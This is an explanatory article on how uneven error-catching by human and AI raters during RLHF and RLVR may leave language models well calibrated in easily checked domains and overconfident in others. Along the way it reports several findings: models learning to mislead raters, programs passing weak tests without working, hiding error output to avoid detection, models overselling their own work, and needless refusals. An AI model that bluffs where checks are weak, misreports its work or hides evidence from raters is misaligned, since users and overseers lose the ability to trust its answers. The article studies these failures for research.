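# Uneven checking by raters and uneven calibration in language models

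## Calibration, honesty and training on ratings

Calibration is how closely a source's confidence matches how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. The same standard applies to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People reading a chatbot's answer often have only its tone to help them decide whether to trust it.

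Developers shape that tone partly by training on ratings. Raters, who may be people or models standing in for them, judge a model's answers, and training makes the answers they favour more common. Raters catch errors more reliably in some domains than in others. If they correct a model nearly every time it bluffs about arithmetic but rarely when it bluffs about tax law, the model might learn to stop bluffing altogether, or it might learn to stop only when the subject is arithmetic.

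### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, an evaluator needs a confidence figure for each answer and a judgement of whether the answer was right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes several sources of confidence: the probabilities a model assigns to the words it produces, the number it gives when asked, and hedging or refusal in its answers. A model's word probabilities may closely match how often it is right even when its stated confidence does not, but ordinary users see only the text.

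The most common summary measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator groups answers by similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each gap by the size of its group. For example, a model might give 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 48 are right (80%), and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 26 are right (65%). The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. A perfect score is zero, though the result depends somewhat on how the evaluator draws the groups.

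The Brier score is the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. An answer at 90% confidence scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, and lower is better. If an answer has a true chance p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on q, so the model does best by stating q = p. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, which is why researchers have used it as a training reward. The absolute difference between confidence and outcome is not a proper scoring rule. If the true chance is 0.7, a model that states 0.7 has an expected difference of 0.42, while one that states 1 has an expected difference of only 0.30.

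AUROC, a measure of ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Researchers at Anthropic used it in 2026 to judge how well models could report whether they had just lied. Training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data, but it reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other types.

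Three invented models, each right 70% of the time, show how the measures come apart.

| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always states 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Always states 95% | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| States 95% on half its answers and 45% on the rest, and is right at those rates | 0 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

The model that always states 70% and the model that varies its confidence are both perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps in deciding which answers to check. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) show in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* that, in general, the Brier score is the squared calibration error plus the variation in outcomes that the confidence figures don't explain. A model can therefore have a lower Brier score than another model and still be worse calibrated.

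### Accuracy, calibration, honesty and caution

Suppose a freelancer asks whether she can deduct the cost of a home office, and the model is about 60% confident that the answer is yes. Its answer is accurate if "yes" is correct. The model is calibrated if, over many questions of this kind, the answers it holds with 60% confidence are right about 60% of the time. It is honest if what it states matches what it believes. Caution is how it handles its doubt, such as by hedging, asking for a missing fact, or declining to answer (abstention).

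In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to say otherwise. They ask a question neutrally several times, then put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as drafting a misleading press release, and compare the answers. They count a statement that contradicts the model's belief as a lie, and a belief that contradicts the facts as an inaccuracy. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty, if anything, fell (−0.60).

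Bluffing about tax law is harder to classify than the lies in that test. Ren and colleagues recorded no lie when a model had no consistent belief, which is when a model is most likely to bluff. Two different failures could lead a model to write "you can certainly deduct this", and a rater would see the same sentence either way. If the model's own estimate was 60%, it misreported its confidence, which is a failure of honesty. If its estimate was 95% and such estimates are usually too high, it reported its confidence honestly but the estimate was poorly calibrated.

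A model can also be too cautious. If it hedges every reply, users can't tell which ones are doubtful. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets of Miscalibration* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts needless refusals as a calibration failure too, since a model that refuses harmless requests behaves as though it had overestimated the chance of harm. If a model starts to bluff less about tax, its judgement may have improved, or it may be refusing to discuss tax at all. An evaluator has to look at abstention and accuracy together to know which.

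### How ratings and automatic checks train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses ratings to change a model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a procedure that starts from a model already trained to follow instructions and then runs roughly as follows.

1. The model writes several answers to each of many prompts.
2. Raters compare the answers and choose the better ones.
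3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score r. In the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points 88%.
4. The original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point.

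The truth of an answer affects this process only through the raters' choices. If a rater prefers a confident, false answer about tax to a hesitant, correct one, the reward model is trained to treat the false answer as better. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a model can exploit the difference between what is good and what raters approve. The reward model also scores many answers that no rater reads, so what it has learned about bluffing in one domain may or may not affect its scores in another.

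In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), as *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) explains, developers replace the reward model with a program that rewards only verifiably correct responses. The program may compare a mathematical result with a reference answer or run tests on the model's code. Lambert describes the training cycle as sampling several answers to each question, adjusting the model towards the correct ones, and repeating. RLVR suits mathematics and programming, where such checks are easy to run, but does not extend easily to questions whose answers are hard to verify.

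Developers now train language models with both automatic checks and human ratings. A program can check every arithmetic answer, but raters have to judge many tax answers themselves. Uneven checking is therefore a normal part of how these systems are built, and careless raters are only part of the cause.

A program that strictly checks answers can still reward bluffing. If it checks only the final number, it rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound calculation and gives nothing extra for an honest "I'm not sure". Hu and colleagues cite this all-or-nothing reward as one reason RLVR can damage calibration even in the domains it covers.

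### Why a rater misses an error

The detection rate, c, is the chance that a rater notices an error when an answer contains one. Casper and colleagues distinguish several causes of a low rate, of which limited attention, limited expertise and limited access matter here.

Raters check answers less carefully when they get tired or bored, and many earn a fixed sum per answer, which gives them a reason to hurry. A rater with three minutes may not look up a section of the tax code, even if she could understand it.

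Raters may also lack the expertise to judge an answer. Even with plenty of time and the relevant statute to hand, a rater may be unable to tell whether the model has applied it correctly. Casper and colleagues class this as a fundamental limitation of RLHF because extra time does not remove it, whereas they think better management can reduce lapses of attention.

Even an attentive expert cannot check what she cannot see. If a model falsely reports that it has searched a client's records with a software tool, a rater who sees only the report cannot know that the search never took place. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that engineers trained on human feedback to grasp an object. The raters watched flat images, and the hand learned to move into their line of sight instead of towards the object.

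In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved that in this situation, under certain conditions, RLHF must produce a system that makes its performance look better than it is, goes to excessive lengths to impress the rater, or does both. Their result concerns missing observations, so it does not automatically cover a rater who sees everything but understands little.

These cases overlap in practice, since a rater who has the tool's log but never opens it is in much the same position as one who was never given it. The distinction still matters for what a model could learn. If raters' lapses of attention are random, the model still gets some correction in every domain, only less of it, whereas a shortage of experts can leave a whole subject almost uncorrected. Hurried raters may produce a similar pattern if they always skip the slow checks.

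### Averages that hide patches

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer, but is right 99% of the time in one domain and 81% of the time in a second, equally large domain. Its overall accuracy is 90%, so its overall ECE is 0, even though it is underconfident by 9 points in the first domain and overconfident by 9 points in the second. A user who relies on the stated confidence would expect 10 wrong answers to 100 questions in the second domain, but will get about 19.

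The overall Brier score hardly helps to detect patchy calibration, which is calibration that is good in some domains and poor in others (or, as here, wrong in opposite directions). This model scores 0.090, and would score 0.082 if it stated 99% and 81% where those figures were true. An evaluator who had only the first score would have no reason to suspect patchy calibration.

Real models show the same cancellation. In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) describe a model with a calibration error of 0.02 on five subjects combined and a higher error on each subject alone. The worst was virology, where the error was 250% higher than the combined error. They also tested LLaMA-65B, a 2023 model, on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and found that its combined error was lower than its error on most single subjects. Small samples make the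 calibration curves for single subjects noisy, which exaggerates the effect a little, but the pattern held on a second dataset with more questions per domain.

The remedy in principle is multicalibration, which requires that within every chosen group of questions, and at every confidence level, the share of right answers matches the stated confidence. The groups may overlap, so one question can count both as mathematics and as secondary-school material. Detommaso and colleagues illustrate the need for it with questions about American state capitals and requests for academic citations in functional analysis, a branch of mathematics. A model could be underconfident about the capitals and overconfident about the citations and still pass an overall calibration test.

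Exact agreement can't be achieved with finite data, so Detommaso and colleagues allow a tolerance, α. A group passes if its average squared calibration error, multiplied by its share of all the questions, stays below α. In the 90% example, each domain contributes 0.5 × 0.09² ≈ 0.004. A rare subject that makes up 1% of questions, with confidence 50 points too high, contributes only 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025. A tolerance loose enough to pass the two large domains would also pass the rare one. Detecting errors in rare domains can require a smaller tolerance, in this case 0.0025 or less.

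The choice of groups matters just as much, because calibration can vary within a single domain. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, looked at answers about computer security to which a predictor, already corrected topic by topic, gave 70% to 80% confidence. Average confidence was 76% and accuracy was 75%. But accuracy was only 50% where the model's written reasoning had weighed several plausible answers, and 91% for the remaining answers.

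*LADDER* (2026), a test of 18 models, measures a model's overall level of confidence separately from its ability to tell its strong domains from its weak ones. The model that states 90% everywhere has exactly the right overall level but none of that ability. Outsiders can seldom check either from published figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense read nine developers' reports on their models, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any.

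### Two hypotheses

Training may instil a general disposition, so that each time a rater marks down a bluff about arithmetic, the model becomes a little less inclined to bluff about anything. Or it may instil habits tied to domains, so that the same corrections change how the model talks about arithmetic but not how it talks about tax law. The truth may lie between the two, with some of the improvement carrying over. For example, if corrections cut the calibration error in arithmetic from 0.20 to 0.05, and the error in tax law falls from 0.20 to 0.17 with no correction there, a fifth of the improvement has carried over.

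Paul Christiano's *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021) posed an early version of the question and proposed a test. Researchers would train a model to answer questions about French sentences. Raters would check its answers about grammar and word meanings but not about tone, and bilingual speakers would then grade its answers about tone. The model already uses tone to predict text, so poor grades would suggest that its answers did not reflect information it already had. Christiano guessed that training on the checked categories alone would not be enough, and thought success was more likely if raters also rewarded answers about tone for being at least plausible.

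That proposal concerns honest answers in general. No published experiment appears to have measured calibration in two domains after raters checked one carefully and the other carelessly, so most of the evidence on the two hypotheses is indirect.

A general disposition need not be a disposition to honesty. Christiano also describes a model that learns to tell people what they want to hear. It would answer honestly where raters check well and bluff where they do not, so its record would look just like that of a model with separate habits in each domain. Something like this may already happen. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work, mostly on tasks that were large or hard to check. He speculates, largely from his own use of the models, that they have a fairly general drive to appear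 successful, mixed with narrower habits.

An experimenter could try to distinguish a habit of bluffing in one domain from approval seeking by keeping the domain fixed and changing how likely a check seems. If a prompt about tax law mentions that an accountant will review the answer, a model that seeks approval should bluff less, while a model with a habit tied to tax law should bluff as much as before.

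## How well raters catch errors in different domains

Researchers measure a detection rate by giving raters answers that the researchers know to be right or wrong and calculating what share of the wrong ones the raters reject. They also count false alarms, which are right answers that raters reject, because a rater who rejected everything would catch every error. *EduPanel* (2026), a test of an AI system that grades teaching videos, planted errors in the system's grades and asked experts how far they agreed with each grade. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and rejected 10% of the correct grades. They caught 55% of the grades that were off by four points and 29% of those off by two.

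The detection rate in a domain thus depends on which errors its answers tend to contain, who rates the answers, and how long the raters spend on them. Few studies hold these factors fixed across domains, so comparisons between domains are rough.

### Subjects that are easy or hard to check

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest comparison with human raters. Participants, mostly non-experts, judged whether each language model output was correct, incorrect or not an answer. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science, and practical text tasks such as reworking a conference schedule. The models date from 2020 to 2023.

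Participants seldom accepted wrong answers to easy addition problems, or to anagrams across a wider range of difficulty. In the other three domains, Zhou and colleagues found no difficulty level at which people missed few enough errors for the model to be safe to rely on. They attribute the difference to how easily people can verify an answer. Anyone can check a proposed anagram by comparing letters, but most people would have to look up the answer to a typical geography question, such as which city is the most populous within 39 km of a little-known town. Participants recognized that hard questions were hard but still often accepted wrong answers to them.

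*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with AI models as raters. The study measured how well raters judged an answer after reading the model's reasoning. Its score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to answers that are easy and hard to judge without the reasoning, so a rater that accepts everything scores 0.5. For three small open models, the scores were 0.73 to 0.78 on two mathematics tests and about 0.63 to 0.69 on two general knowledge tests.

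Zhu and colleagues then rewrote the reasoning to make errors easier to spot. Comparing an answer with other attempts at the same question and pointing out where they diverged helped in mathematics, but not reliably with factual questions. Scores on factual questions rose consistently only after a stronger model had checked each claim. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a calculation can be tested for consistency on the page, whereas a factual claim needs outside evidence. For example, a rater can check the subtraction in an answer about tax as she reads, but she needs the tax code to know whether the deduction applies.

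Even mathematics is hard to check for someone who does not know enough of it. *Evaluating language models for mathematics through interactions* describes participants who doubted that they could solve a problem themselves and then rated a wrong solution as completely correct. It reports these as individual cases and gives no overall rate. By contrast, in a study by Zhu and colleagues, 19 undergraduates who had passed a mathematics test correctly judged about 84% of answers to competition problems when they saw only the answer, and 81% when they also saw the model's reasoning.

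### Reading and programming under time limits

The best-known experiment on raters' errors is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). People judged the output of two models before and after RLHF. Each model had about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which was small even in 2024.

Wen and colleagues tested evaluators on reading comprehension and programming, sampling 250 questions for each task and paying more for correct judgements. In the reading task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program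 worked, and could write tests and run the code.

For the reading task, the study tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one trained on general chat preferences. For programming, it had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so it used an automatic substitute that rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. It used two tests because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

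| Task and source of reward | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

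The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across the three set-ups, while the share of correct answers barely changed.

Guessing would give an error rate of about 50% on the reading task, so the raters were not much better than chance to begin with, and in one case they ended up worse than chance. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which most people would take about 15 minutes to read. Raters caught more of the errors in programs, but they also had more time, different training and the means to run the code, so the gap between the two tasks can't be attributed to subject alone.

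In the programming results, raters' judgements correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two easy tests used as the reward (0.59) than with whether it really worked (0.49). The correlation with the two-test reward was nearly as high as the correlation between two raters' judgements of the same program (0.63).

After RLHF, the model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a rater wrote, whereas before RLHF they typically failed the first. One of the later programs passed all of its rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full test set, while the earlier model's attempt passed 58.3%. The later programs were also more convoluted, which led raters to rely on tests instead of reading the code. On the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but afterwards the evidence was more convincing and the arguments no longer contradicted themselves.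 In one case, the trained model made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree.

Lower effort does not explain the decline. Raters used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540). Depending on the set-up, 71% to 90% of raters made more errors after RLHF. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. They point out that developers often use ratings from untrained users who may spend only a minute on each, so a limit of three to ten minutes is not especially strict.

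### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training may account for much of the increase. They found that the code for the reading task cut the stories very short before the model saw them. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the questions had lost the information needed to answer them. The reward models were not given the stories at all. Because the model usually lacked the information it needed and the reward models could not recognise a right answer, training could do little except make the answers sound more plausible.

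Chandna and colleagues re-ran the training with the general chat reward model, using the full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. It did not fall as the reward rose, though it had done so when they reproduced the original set-up. In the programming task, the experiment's code cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and capped the length of the model's answers. They suggest that the cap alone might have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read.

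They had a limited computing budget and did not retrain the programming model, test the other reading reward model or repeat the human study. They also report that Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as intentional, because real raters often cannot check a long document, although the original paper doesn't mention it.

The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It affects the detection rates less, because human raters missed between 30% and 47% of the wrong answers even before RLHF, and missed more when the arguments and programs looked better. Because the stories were shortened, the reading task also happens to be an example of a domain where nobody can check the answers. What the model learned from that task may be a poor guide to ordinary training, but a better guide to training on questions that raters cannot settle.

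Zhu and colleagues later found a smaller effect of the same kind in models that other developers had trained. They compared versions of two open models before and after direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on raters' choices without a separate reward model. For one model, they took wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that AI raters had accepted without seeing the reasoning. When shown the reasoning, the raters caught 72% of these errors from the version before optimisation and 60% from the version after. The two versions made different mistakes, so the comparison is not exact.

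### What raters read

Raters do not always reach the end of an answer. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) paid 300 people on the crowdsourcing site Prolific $3 each for a tutorial and ten comparisons of chatbot answers. The researchers blurred the text except where the participant pointed the mouse, so they could record which words each person read and for how long.

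Participants paused on about 55% of the words in the answers, though even a full reading would fall short of 100% because people take in words like "the" at a glance. They read the beginnings closely and skipped more towards the end, especially in the answer they later rejected. Raters are therefore more likely to miss an error in the last sentence than one in the first, and less likely to give credit for a caveat at the end.

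de Langis and colleagues found no sign that people who read less disagreed more with other raters. But agreement is a poor guide to detection, since two people who both skip the last line will both miss the error in it. Suppose two raters work independently and each catches an error in a wrong answer with probability c. They agree with probability c² + (1 − c)², which is 68% if c is 0.8, and also 68% if c is 0.2.

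Agreement was modest, with a reported Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25. James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus* that alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers do not break the reading patterns down by subject, and they left out the longest conversations, where raters might well skip more.

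### Crowd workers and experts

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares the judgments of crowd workers and screened experts on MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two raters from each group judged each pair of answers. The main analysis covers the 2,885 pairs on which the two raters in each group agreed. Even on these pairs, the groups gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time. They picked opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs, and in the other disagreements one group called a tie while the other picked a winner. Across the whole dataset, the share of pairs with opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how Jha resolved disagreements within a group.

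The six models ranked the same with either group's labels because many of the differences between the labels cancelled out, but this was partly luck. Two neighbouring models were so close that they had a 38% chance of swapping places, and Jha estimates that changing the raters would alter a ranking of ten models 86% of the time. Differences on single items may matter more for reward models, which learn from individual labels, though the study did not test this.

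None of these figures measures how often raters missed errors, because the raters were stating preferences and the dataset has no answer key. The experts' preferences can't serve as an answer key either, since the two experts on a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time.

Experts agree more when they judge correctness and know what to look for. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, hired specialists in mathematics and 30 college subjects at $250 an hour to judge answers to questions with images. Over several pilot rounds, the share of answers on which all three assigned experts agreed about correctness rose from 61% to 75%, largely because the researchers began telling them to focus on major errors and omissions. Some of that gain probably came from ignoring doubtful cases, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil, rather than from catching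 more mistakes. The figures combine all subjects, so they don't show whether accountants agree more than biologists.

The experts also read the reasoning behind answers whose final result was right and found flaws in about 40% of them. A program that compared only the final results would have marked all of these answers correct.

Specialists may need little prompting to look for mistakes in their own field. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), all ten experts noticed some kind of incorrect content in a model's answers without a checklist, and they did not report notably more with one. The researchers did not plant the errors, so nobody knows how many the experts missed. The experts also noticed that some wrong answers contained tangential background that hid the main error and made it harder to verify.

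### AI graders

Models used in place of human raters also have weak spots, but mathematics is again among the easier subjects. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could find solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Measured against expert labels, the model had an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect. The F1 score combines the share of faulty solutions that the model flags with the share of flagged solutions that are actually faulty.

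Yasunaga and colleagues gave AI graders pairs of answers from several domains and asked which was better, so guessing would be right half the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right on 94.5% of pairs that tested for social bias but only 55.5% of those involving code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better on code, at 65.1%, and worse on bias, at 76.8%. Much better models have replaced these two from 2024, so the levels are out of date. Still, each was right on 72% of pairs overall, which shows that two graders with the same average can be weak in different domains.

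Whether a rater catches an error can also depend on the type of error. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two somewhat older models, Pixtral-Large and Qwen2.5-VL, as reviewers of scientific manuscripts containing 145 verified errors. The table gives the share of errors each model caught when given the text without the figures.

| Type of error | Pixtral-Large | Qwen2.5-VL |
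|---|---|---|
| Invalid statistical claims and p-values | 67% | 28% |
| Numbers that contradict each other | 36% | 1% |
| Trends reported the wrong way round | 0% | 0% |

Overall, the two models caught 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when prompted to verify the manuscript. They could therefore catch some of the errors they missed in ordinary reviews, but a model trained only on those ordinary reviews would get no correction for reversed trends.

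AI graders may also learn to judge like less expert people. Jha ran three open models from 2026 on MultiPref, and all three agreed more often with the crowd workers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The cause is unknown. Swapping the order of the two answers also reversed 24% to 45% of the models' verdicts.

### The raters behind commercial models

None of these experiments tested the raters who train a commercial model, but they show how widely rating conditions can vary. Pay, for example, ranged from $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons to $250 an hour. To estimate how often a developer's raters catch errors in tax answers, an outsider would need to know who judged those answers, how long they had, what they could look up, and how they performed on answers with known errors.

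Published accounts of how models are trained can omit even the basic method. Zhou and colleagues listed the specific form of RLHF behind GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of GPT-4 as unknown. Yasunaga and colleagues at Meta describe in detail how they recruited, paid and instructed the people who labeled their benchmark, but a company's training labels can come from quite different people.

Public datasets provide only some of the missing evidence. Jha looked for other public datasets that would allow a comparison of raters and had to reject two well-known ones. PRISM assigns a single participant to each conversation, so no two people judge the same item, and HelpSteer2 gives combined scores without identifying the raters. Neither can show whether a second, more careful reader would have caught an error that the first missed.

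## How the chance of being checked changes the reward for caution

When raters miss errors, some wrong answers get the same reward as right ones, so a model gains less by admitting doubt. A simple, purely illustrative calculation shows how strong this effect could be.

Suppose a language model can either answer a question confidently or hedge. A confident answer earns a reward of 1, or 0 if the rater catches an error in it. A hedge, such as "you may be able to deduct this, but ask an accountant", earns a fixed reward h between 0 and 1. In real RLHF, h would depend on how highly raters tend to rate hedges.

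### The hedging threshold

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the chance that it is wrong and the rater notices is (1 − p)c. A confident answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − p)c on average. Hedging pays when h is larger than this, which means when

p < 1 − (1 − h)/c.

The table gives this threshold for a hedge that scores 0.6. The last column gives the threshold when a caught error scores −1 instead of 0.

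| Detection rate (c) | Hedging pays if p is below (caught error earns 0) | Hedging pays if p is below (caught error costs 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | Never pays | 0.33 |

Without the penalty, a model with a 50% chance of being right earns more by hedging where raters catch 90% of errors, but more by bluffing where they catch 50%. Where raters catch only 30%, even an answer that is certain to be wrong gets past them 70% of the time, so it earns 0.7 on average, which is more than the hedge earns.

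Hedging never increases the expected reward when c is at or below 1 − h, which is 0.4 in this example. Real raters can fall below that level, as they did after RLHF in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues.

This matters even if the language model has no information about its raters, because reinforcement learning makes behaviour that earns more reward more common. The model's behaviour can also change the detection rate, c. In one example that Lang and colleagues analyse, RLHF selects a policy that runs a command with its error messages suppressed, so the rater sees no sign of a failure. If hiding evidence lowers c for a wrong answer from 0.9 to 0.3, the answer's average reward rises from 0.1 to 0.7.

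A developer could compensate for a low detection rate with a larger penalty. Raising the threshold to 0.56 would require a penalty of 2 for each caught error at c = 0.3, and 17 at c = 0.05. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) studies the same trade-off with a home exam. Students report their own scores, between 0 and 1, and the teacher retests some students in class.

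In the scheme that Meir and colleagues prove optimal, students who report a score at or below a cutoff receive the cutoff as their grade without a retest. Above the cutoff, the chance of a retest rises with the reported score. With a cutoff of 0.5, the teacher must retest 44% of students who report 0.9 if the lowest grade she can give is 0, but only 21% if it is −1. At these rates, a student who lies can expect a grade of at most 0.5, which she could have had without lying. The result assumes that a retest reveals a student's true score, so it does not cover a rater who reads a tax answer without understanding it.

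A developer could instead raise the reward for hedging. At c = 0.3, a hedge reward of about 0.87 would restore the threshold of 0.56 without any penalty. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested a reward for "I don't know" in RLVR. Changing the size of this reward directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The experiments varied the hedge reward h, not the detection rate, so they support only part of the calculation.

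### Why accuracy can improve while caution disappears

Right answers still earn more on average than wrong ones when raters miss some errors. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 1 − c on average, so at c = 0.3 a right answer earns 0.3 more. If raters also reject right answers with probability f, the difference shrinks to c − f.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers in RLVR, gives the same expression for the strength of the learning signal when the checker's mistakes are random. As long as c − f is positive, training still favours right answers, though perhaps more weakly.

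The reward for a hedge, however, stays at h while the average reward for a wrong answer rises, so hedging can lose its advantage over answering wrongly. A model could therefore become more accurate about tax law and stop expressing doubt about it during the same training. Experiments with unchecked verdicts test more directly what training does in such cases.

### Stated confidence when raters miss errors

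A developer might try to avoid the problem by having the model state its confidence and scoring the figure with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. This works only if the verdicts are correct. A proper scoring rule rewards the model for stating the true chance of whatever event the developer scores. If missed errors count as correct, that event is the rater's approval, and its probability is

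1 − (1 − p)c.

A model that is right 60% of the time gets the best expected score by stating 64% where c is 0.9 and 88% where c is 0.3. The scoring rule has worked as designed in both domains, but the model is overconfident by 4 points in the first and 28 points in the second.

Testing the model afterwards with the same raters could not reveal the problem. They would approve 88% of the answers that carry 88% confidence, so the model's ECE measured against their verdicts would be 0. Its Brier score against those verdicts would look better in the carelessly checked domain (0.11) than in the carefully checked one (0.23), but against the truth the scores would be 0.32 and 0.24, respectively.

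Methods that adjust a model's confidence after training have a similar weakness if developers fit them to faulty verdicts. *LWCal* (2026) reports that three standard methods can become unreliable when calibration labels contain errors, though its tests used tabular data and did not include language models.

Missed errors can distort the confidence figures without changing the ranking of answers. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove that a broad class of labelling errors preserves the order of the underlying probabilities. This class includes errors that labellers make more often when the underlying probability is closer to 50%. Within a single domain with fixed error rates, the best confidence figure to state always rises with p if c is greater than f.

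Stated confidence can rank less accurate answers above more accurate ones when two domains have different detection rates. A model that is right 80% of the time in arithmetic, where c is 0.9, gets the best score by stating 82%. If it is right only half the time in tax law, where c is 0.3, it gets the best score there by stating 85%. A user who sorted the answers by confidence would trust the tax answers more. AUROC could therefore be high within each domain but poor when an evaluator pools the two.

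In principle, a developer who knew the error rates could undo the distortion. Menon and colleagues' formula converts a stated confidence q back into p = (q − (1 − c))/(c − f). With c = 0.3 and no false rejections, 88% becomes 60% again. But a developer who wrongly believed c was 0.35 would get 66%. If c equalled f, the verdicts would contain no information about whether an answer was right.

### Raters who reject correct answers

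False rejections push confidence the other way. When raters miss some errors and also reject a share f of right answers, the chance of approval becomes

(1 − f)p + (1 − c)(1 − p).

Gupta and Joshi report error rates for two automatic checkers on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of right ones. A language model used as a checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. The table applies the formula to these checkers and to the two invented raters from earlier.

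| Rater | c | f | Best figure to state if right 60% of the time | If right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, invented | 0.90 | 0 | 64% | 91% |
| Careless, invented | 0.30 | 0 | 88% | 97% |
| Rule-based checker | 1.00 | 0.104 | 54% | 81% |
| Language model checker | 0.664 | 0.162 | 64% | 79% |

The rule-based checker would produce underconfidence at every level of accuracy above zero. The language model checker would make a model overconfident on questions it gets right less than about 67% of the time, and underconfident on easier ones. This overconfidence and underconfidence partly cancel in an average, so a developer could overlook them even within one domain.

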